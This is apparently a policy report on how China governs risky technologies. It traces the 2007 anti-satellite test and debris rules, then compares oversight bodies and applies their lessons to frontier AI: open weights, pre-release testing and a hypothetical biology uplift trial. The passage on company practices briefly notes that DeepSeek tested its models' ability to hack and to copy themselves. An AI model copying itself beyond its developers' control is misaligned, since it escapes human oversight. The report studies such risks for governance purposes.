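Jeffrey Lewis and Gregory Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, went to China in 2007 and talked to people familiar with the anti-satellite programme. By their account, engineers had followed American and Soviet anti-satellite work since 1971 and began serious development in the early 1980s, and the test took place when the technology was ready. Lewis insisted on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2007), that the Chinese participants all described a process driven by technology rather than operational needs.

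The engineers seem to have estimated the debris fairly accurately. *A Different View of China's ASAT Test*, a summary of a talk by Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens (2007), says that officials probably heard that the added risk of damage to another satellite was about 1 per cent. An engineer might find that acceptable, but a leader who heard that the test would add thousands of fragments to an orbit every country uses might have asked more questions. If this account is right, the people who wanted to run the test did assess the danger, but they left out how foreigners would react.

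Many of the people they spoke to considered the test a policy failure. These insiders know far more than foreign commentators, but they also had a motive to describe a provocation as a technical project that went wrong politically. Their anonymity makes the account hard to check. But the competing explanations often rest on weaker evidence. Kulacki (2009) complained that many translators working for the US government's open-source service had no training in aerospace or Chinese military terminology and missed important nuances.

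No public record shows whether Hu knew the date, whether anyone briefed him on the debris, or whether the twelve-day delay was deliberate or the result of confusion. Only the papers of the Central Military Commission and the Standing Committee, which remain secret, could settle these questions. The evidence that the foreign ministry was not informed is much stronger, and even analysts who disagree about Hu mostly accept it.

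### Rules that did not cover the missile

China already had rules on safe launches when it destroyed the satellite. Since 2001, owners have had to register objects they put into orbit, and the foreign ministry passes the details to the United Nations. Since December 2002, anyone planning a civilian launch has needed a permit from the defence-industry authorities. They must apply nine months ahead and explain how they will prevent pollution and debris. But only non-military launches need these permits, so the missile did not require one.

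In 2009 the defence-industry administration added interim measures on limiting debris from ordinary causes, such as leftover fuel that explodes in a spent rocket stage. Joint civilian-military rules became unavoidable once private companies entered the sector. The State Council opened the space industry to private investment in 2014, and about 600 commercial firms have appeared since. They needed both civilian licences and military launch sites, and their rockets use much the same technology as missiles. In 2019 the defence-industry administration and the military's Equipment Development Department issued a joint notice on developing, testing and launching commercial rockets.

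The two chains do cooperate on such practical matters, because a company needs both to reach orbit. This dependence is shrinking slightly, since a state-owned company now runs a commercial launch site on Hainan island.

### Commercial launchers and the space law

The old rules are no longer adequate for the number of satellites in orbit and planned. Shanghai's state-controlled Thousand Sails network had 108 satellites in orbit by March 2026 and plans more than 15,000. A second state network, Guowang, plans about 13,000. Together, the two networks would have far more satellites than the roughly 16,000 that all countries now have in orbit, a figure from China Daily's *Governance of outer space critical for world peace* (2026).

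In late 2025 the China National Space Administration (CNSA) received new responsibility for overseeing commercial space and published a plan for the years to 2027. The *Action Plan to Promote the High-Quality and Safe Development of Commercial Spaceflight* (2025) lists launch licences, registration, debris and space traffic among the subjects that urgently need laws, regulations or policy documents. The agency still considered the rules incomplete nearly nineteen years after the test.

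Some of the CNSA's proposals would give companies a financial reason to clean up. Operators might have to pay a deposit or guarantee that they will bring their satellites down safely. Compulsory insurance would cover damage to other people, and several departments would jointly supervise compensation. The agency also wants China to keep its own catalogue of debris, share the data and warn commercial operators of possible collisions. The army has much of the tracking equipment needed for this, so the CNSA, which ranks below a ministry, would have to ask for its help.

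The plan does at least as much to promote the industry as to regulate it. It creates a national investment fund, opens state laboratories to companies and drops the requirement that satellite makers hold a weapons production licence. The CNSA therefore both promotes and regulates the industry, two roles that were split in China's nuclear industry when it got a separate regulator in 1984. In July 2026 a body under the defence-industry administration published a list of 271 recognised space organisations, though being listed is not a safety licence. *China unveils first official commercial space roster* (Chang, 2026) interprets the list as a way of identifying and supporting established players.

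The space law would give all this a firmer legal basis. In April 2026, Shan promised faster work on space legislation, according to Xinhua's *China advances space industry to new stage of high-quality development* (2026), but no law seems to have passed by early December. How the law treats the military will matter as much as when it passes. If it covers only civilian and commercial activity, as the 2002 permits do, another missile test would again fall outside the rules.

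China's diplomats have moved faster than its legislators. In a position paper of 23 October 2026, China urged governments to register their space objects and, where necessary, notify each other of launches, collision risks and falling debris. It also asked them to stop commercial companies from unlawfully interfering in other countries' wars. Chinese experts told state television that a government that knowingly tolerates such interference should bear responsibility for it. Yet the United States, the European Union, Japan and Taiwan have sanctioned Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for supplying Russia with images after it invaded Ukraine.

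### Did debris change China's conduct?

China kept testing anti-satellite technology after 2007 but stopped leaving long-lived debris. Secure World Foundation counts over a dozen known or suspected tests since 2005, and only the one in January 2007 left fragments in orbit for years. In January 2010, for example, the army hit a ballistic missile at an altitude of about 250 kilometres. Neither the target nor the interceptor was in orbit, so the fragments soon fell back to Earth.

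This is a real change, but concern about debris may not be the main reason for it. The army had already proved that it could hit a satellite, and missile targets let it practise with similar equipment while also developing missile defence. It had also seen how much trouble the first test caused with the United States, India, Japan and Russia. China has kept the option of destroying another satellite. American intelligence concluded in 2021 that China had fielded missiles for destroying satellites in low orbits. In December 2022 China was one of nine countries that voted against a UN resolution calling for an end to destructive anti-satellite missile tests. AsiaOne's *China opposes arms race in space, official document shows* (2026) reported that the 2026 position paper opposes weapons and an arms race in space, but the paper does not promise to forgo such tests.

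The government has become better at explaining its launches, though not always more honest. It announced the 2010 test promptly and described it as missile defence, as it has done with several tests since. In May 2013 a rocket from Xichang climbed far higher than the 2007 missile. The Chinese Academy of Sciences called it a scientific experiment, but Secure World Foundation finds that the evidence fits an anti-satellite test better. If so, a civilian institution knew enough this time to provide a cover story. Better coordination between the military and civilian chains helped the government give a consistent explanation, but it did not give other countries more warning.

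Ordinary launches have improved less than weapons tests. In August 2024 a CASC rocket carried the first 18 Thousand Sails satellites into orbit from the military launch centre at Taiyuan. Its upper stage then broke up and left more than 300 trackable pieces, according to US Space Command. The breakup was an accident, but the same type of stage had also broken up in 2022. Debris rules are supposed to ensure that used stages are disposed of reliably, yet this one broke up after a launch that involved a state company, a military launch site and a commercial customer.

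China is much more exposed to space debris than it was in 2007, when it had no space station. In November 2025 a suspected debris strike cracked a window of the Shenzhou-20 spacecraft, and three astronauts returned nine days late in another capsule. The CNSA completed its plan for commercial space four days after they landed. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a plan covering everything from insurance to satellite data takes months to write, but the accident gave China's military space programme a direct interest in the civilian agency's debris rules.

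## What carries over to advanced AI and what does not

Networks, reactors, viruses and satellites do harm in very different ways, but China's leaders set up similar committees to deal with most of them. This table compares the arrangements on the points that matter most for AI.

| | Cybersecurity | Nuclear technology | Biosafety | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Xi from 2014, reportedly Cai Qi since 2023 | Zhou Enlai in 1962; today the State Council itself approves reactors | Xi's Central National Security Commission stands above the mechanism | None for the whole sector |
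| Office | CAC | In 1962, inside the National Defence Industry Office | Required by law, location unclear | Separate military and civilian staffs |
| Legal basis | Party decisions, then the Cybersecurity Law | A Party decision in 1962, the Nuclear Safety Law since 2018 | Biosecurity Law | Permit rules of 2002, no space law yet |
| Technical staff | Split between the CAC, the police and the industry ministry | About 1,000 at the safety regulator by the mid-2010s | Spread across ministries, with too few inspectors | Mostly in the army and state companies |
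| Power to stop an activity | The CAC can freeze a company's service | The regulator can hold up a plant, and the State Council can halt all approvals | Health and agriculture authorities can refuse experiments | Civilian permits do not cover military launches |
| Trigger for reform | Deadlock between agencies | Plans for power stations near cities, later Fukushima | SARS, a laboratory leak, gene-edited babies, COVID-19 | Growth of commercial launches |
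| Link to the military | The army's chief of staff sat on the 2014 group | Separate rules for military facilities | Military organs belong to the mechanism | Separate chain of command |

### What recurs and what varies

Top leaders chaired the cybersecurity and nuclear bodies, and Xi's security commission ranks above the biosafety mechanism. Space is the exception, since each of its leading groups covered a single project. An existing agency usually did the office work, which gives the chair staff who know the field but can also let an agency with a stake in the decisions draft the body's papers. For example, the industry ministry housed the cybersecurity group that had stalled by 2012, and the agency that develops nuclear energy houses the nuclear emergency committee's office. An AI body could easily have this problem, because the NDRC, the science ministry and the industry ministry are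 all responsible for promoting AI.

Reform often followed a shock, most obviously in biosafety. But China set up its nuclear safety regulator before Chernobyl and before it had a working nuclear power station. This is the best precedent for overseeing AI before a disaster happens. However, other countries had by then been running power reactors for thirty years, so China could borrow rules that had already been tried, an advantage Chinese officials lack with AI.

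Local versions of the central body are also common, and provincial cyberspace offices already receive companies' AI filings. These local bodies may be a weak point because of the incentives local leaders face. Graylin and colleagues found that these leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, so a governor with a promising AI company in the province has several reasons to want its next model released. The nuclear regulator avoided some of this pressure by running its own regional offices.

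The power to stop an activity varies most across technologies. It works best where someone needs permission in advance, as with a new reactor or an experiment on Nipah virus, but the army needed no civilian permit to destroy a satellite in 2007. AI falls in between, because a company must register a public chatbot but can train the underlying model without permission.

### How AI differs

The Chinese state ran the country's nuclear bomb programme and still owns its main nuclear companies, but private companies build many of China's best AI models. These companies would probably obey an order from the central government, as DiDi did. The harder problem is that a company's managers learn of a danger before any official does, and they have strong reasons to release the model anyway. Graylin and colleagues report that text chatbots earn little inside China and that a growing share of the laboratories'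 revenue comes from abroad. Central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups. As shareholders, they might hear about problems sooner, but they would also profit from the release.

A bigger difference is that AI models can be easily copied. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without the developer's help. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing advanced models, points out that nobody can contain weights after publication. Of the older technologies, viruses come closest because they also multiply. But when SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, officials could stop it by quarantining 862 people, which would not work for a file on thousands of computers.

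AI also changes much faster than the rules for older technologies did. China went almost twenty years without replacing its list of dangerous human pathogens. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a more capable version three months later, so a list of dangerous models could be out of date within months. Rules would last longer if they covered abilities, such as helping a beginner grow a virus, rather than specific models.

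Such rules depend on tests, and the science of testing AI is young. A nuclear inspector can compare the height of a sea wall with the highest expected flood. For biology, the framework published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. One red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining harmful biological agents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework recommends testing for this with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Both consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, so a high score shows that a model knows a lot of biology, but not that it could help a beginner complete the practical work.

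Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group includes Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, compared 24 countries and found most were stronger in institutions than in testing and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. China's nuclear regulator could also ask the IAEA for an outside review, but no international body yet offers one for frontier AI. Several people Graylin and colleagues met at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 favoured an IAEA-style standard for safety testing.

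Other features make AI easier to oversee. Few companies can train a frontier model, and the number is shrinking. Exhibitors at the Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. A regulator would have only a few leading laboratories to watch, compared with the 58 working reactors that the nuclear regulator oversaw in 2025.

The scarcity of chips should also help, but many of the chips are outside China. Graylin and colleagues write that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they access through partners abroad. Chinese inspectors can't freely inspect a data centre in another country, though the CAC could demand the training records from the company in China. Scarcity may also make safety testing worse. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing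 power for it. Those people had an obvious interest in saying so, but safety tests do need many of the same chips as training.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware too. A senior engineer at Z.ai told the Jamestown Foundation that few people have enough computing power to use China's best open models on a scale that would threaten the country. This is more reassuring about mass cyberattacks than about pathogens. A small group seeking help with a laboratory procedure might need only a few hundred answers, which it could get from a rented server.

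### The Chinese debate on open weights

Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Chinese supporters of this policy see it partly as a response to American chip controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. When a company publishes its weights, developers elsewhere improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Government offices, banks and the army can also run it on their own computers, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. Companies have their own reasons for publishing weights, too; a Z.ai manager said Americans "just don't accept your API" when a Chinese company offers a model only online.

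Critics inside China mostly want limits on openness. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting open-source technology into three tiers:

- Basic technology would need only a filing.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Technology central to national security would normally stay closed.

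The legal scholar Huang Li wants a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. Her test is closer to what a pathogen warning requires, because it is based on what the model can do. Under Chen's tiers, somebody would still have to decide which tier a model belongs in. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that without reliable tests some of these judgements may be wrong, and that a dangerous model wrongly judged safe to release would spread worldwide.

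The government has not settled its policy on open models. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July encouraged open source but also called for measures against loss of control. That month, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought the rules might soon change. Reuters reported that officials had been discussing export limits with companies and that the limits could cover even unreleased models. Yet laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai that nobody was pressing them to close their models. They may not have heard of the plans, or the plans may have been narrower than the reports suggested.

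The draft export controls of October 2026 support the second explanation. The title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that the draft targets the strongest systems, but it would give new open-source releases automatic licences. AI Safety in China summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that on 22 October an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became public that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

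Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but did not consider the risk serious enough to do so. He thinks a demonstration that a model had helped someone develop a new pathogen might change their minds, but doubts that fear of political dissent would, since the government already watches its domestic internet closely. Even after such a demonstration, officials could order companies to remove dangerous material from the training data and still let them publish the models. Webster also thinks officials may feel safe waiting because leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, so American companies will probably encounter new dangers first. But this lag helps only if those companies find the dangers and tell others about them.

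### What companies do before release

Chinese companies must pass the CAC's tests before offering a chatbot to the public, but most checks for catastrophic risks are voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen companies promised to assess models before release and to have people attack them to find weaknesses. A July 2025 update to these commitments added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it has not published the results.

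Moonshot went further in October 2026 by removing hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before release while keeping the model's general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Those skills are also useful for hacking, so the change probably reduced the danger without eliminating it.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so whenever another company releases a stronger model, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous one and still meet it. The standard makes some sense for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to repair their software. It would make much less sense for pathogens, because a second dangerous model could still reach people who had no access to the first.

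Other companies have made smaller changes. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and ByteDance has set up a new safety department. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for business reasons, then resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. None of these steps requires a company to tell the government about a dangerous test result.

### An invented warning

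In a hypothetical case, a private Chinese company plans to publish the weights of a new model in three weeks. Its safety team asks twenty biology students to carry out a long laboratory procedure with a harmless microbe. Making a dangerous pathogen would require some of the same skills. Ten of the students are allowed to use the model, and the team has switched off its refusals because users could remove them after publication. Seven of those ten succeed, compared with three of the ten without the model.

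The result is worrying but uncertain. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in eleven. The team would need roughly 25 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a real effect of this size by the usual statistical standard. A trial that large would probably take longer than three weeks.

The company's own staff hear first under all three designs.

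| | Existing regulators | Dedicated authority | Party security body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears next | The CAC, if the company tells it | The authority, if the model needs a permit | The body's office, if the CAC or a security ministry passes the warning on |
| Who can judge it | Research institutes and outside biologists | The authority's staff and the institutes it hires | Cleared specialists, including army biologists |
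| Who can stop the release | The CAC, though its formal power covers public services | The authority | The chair, through orders to a ministry |
| Where it could stall | Inside the company, or between the CAC and the NDRC | In a dispute over the permit list or the evidence | On the way to the chair |

Under the existing regulators, the warning could easily stay inside the company. The national standard for filings does not mention biological weapons, so managers could complete the process without reporting the trial. Rules on AI incidents might not require a report either, since nobody has been harmed yet. The company would also have to register the release with the commerce ministry, but the registration form covers only the transfer.

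If the head of safety persuaded the managers to tell the CAC, the agency would probably turn to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has the skill to test the model but also builds competing ones. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a rival's unreleased model. The CAC could refuse to register the company's chatbot, but that alone would not stop anyone from downloading the weights. A phone call to the managers would probably delay publication, but the CAC might hesitate to call if the NDRC wanted the model released and the only evidence was a trial with twenty students.

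If China had passed the first CASS draft law and this model had been on the list of AI needing a permit, the company would have needed the dedicated authority's permission before training it. If the trial showed that the risk had changed, the company might have to apply again, and the authority would have 45 days to decide, with a possible 10-day extension. That could be long enough for a larger trial. The company would also have to wait for approval, whereas under the present rules it can release the weights unless someone intervenes.

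The office could still struggle to use this authority. If the model was not on the list, the office would have to find a "significant risk" before suspending the company's work, and the company's lawyers could argue that the trial did not prove one. The office would need its own biologists to answer them. It would also be responsible for promoting AI, so its leaders might prefer to accept the company's reading of the data.

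A Party security body could settle the matter fastest once its chair knew about it, because the chair could call in army biologists and overrule the NDRC the same day. But the CAC or the state security ministry would first have to pass on the warning, and the body's office would have to shorten it without leaving out the doubts about the evidence. Guangdong's secret report on SARS sat unopened for three days in 2003. A similar delay here could use up a significant part of the three weeks.

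Secrecy could also let the same danger appear elsewhere. The body might forbid publication and give the model to government laboratories without telling other companies why. If a competitor built a model with the same ability a few months later and had never run such a trial, it could publish the weights without knowing about the danger.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to adopt policies stating in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards. The invented company could have promised to delay publication and tell the CAC whenever a model raised beginners' success rate by more than 20 percentage points in a trial. The gap in its trial was 40 points, so the managers would have had to report it without waiting to see whether a larger trial confirmed it. A two-day deadline, like the one China already sets for reporting software flaws,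 would get the warning to the CAC while the weights were still on the company's servers.
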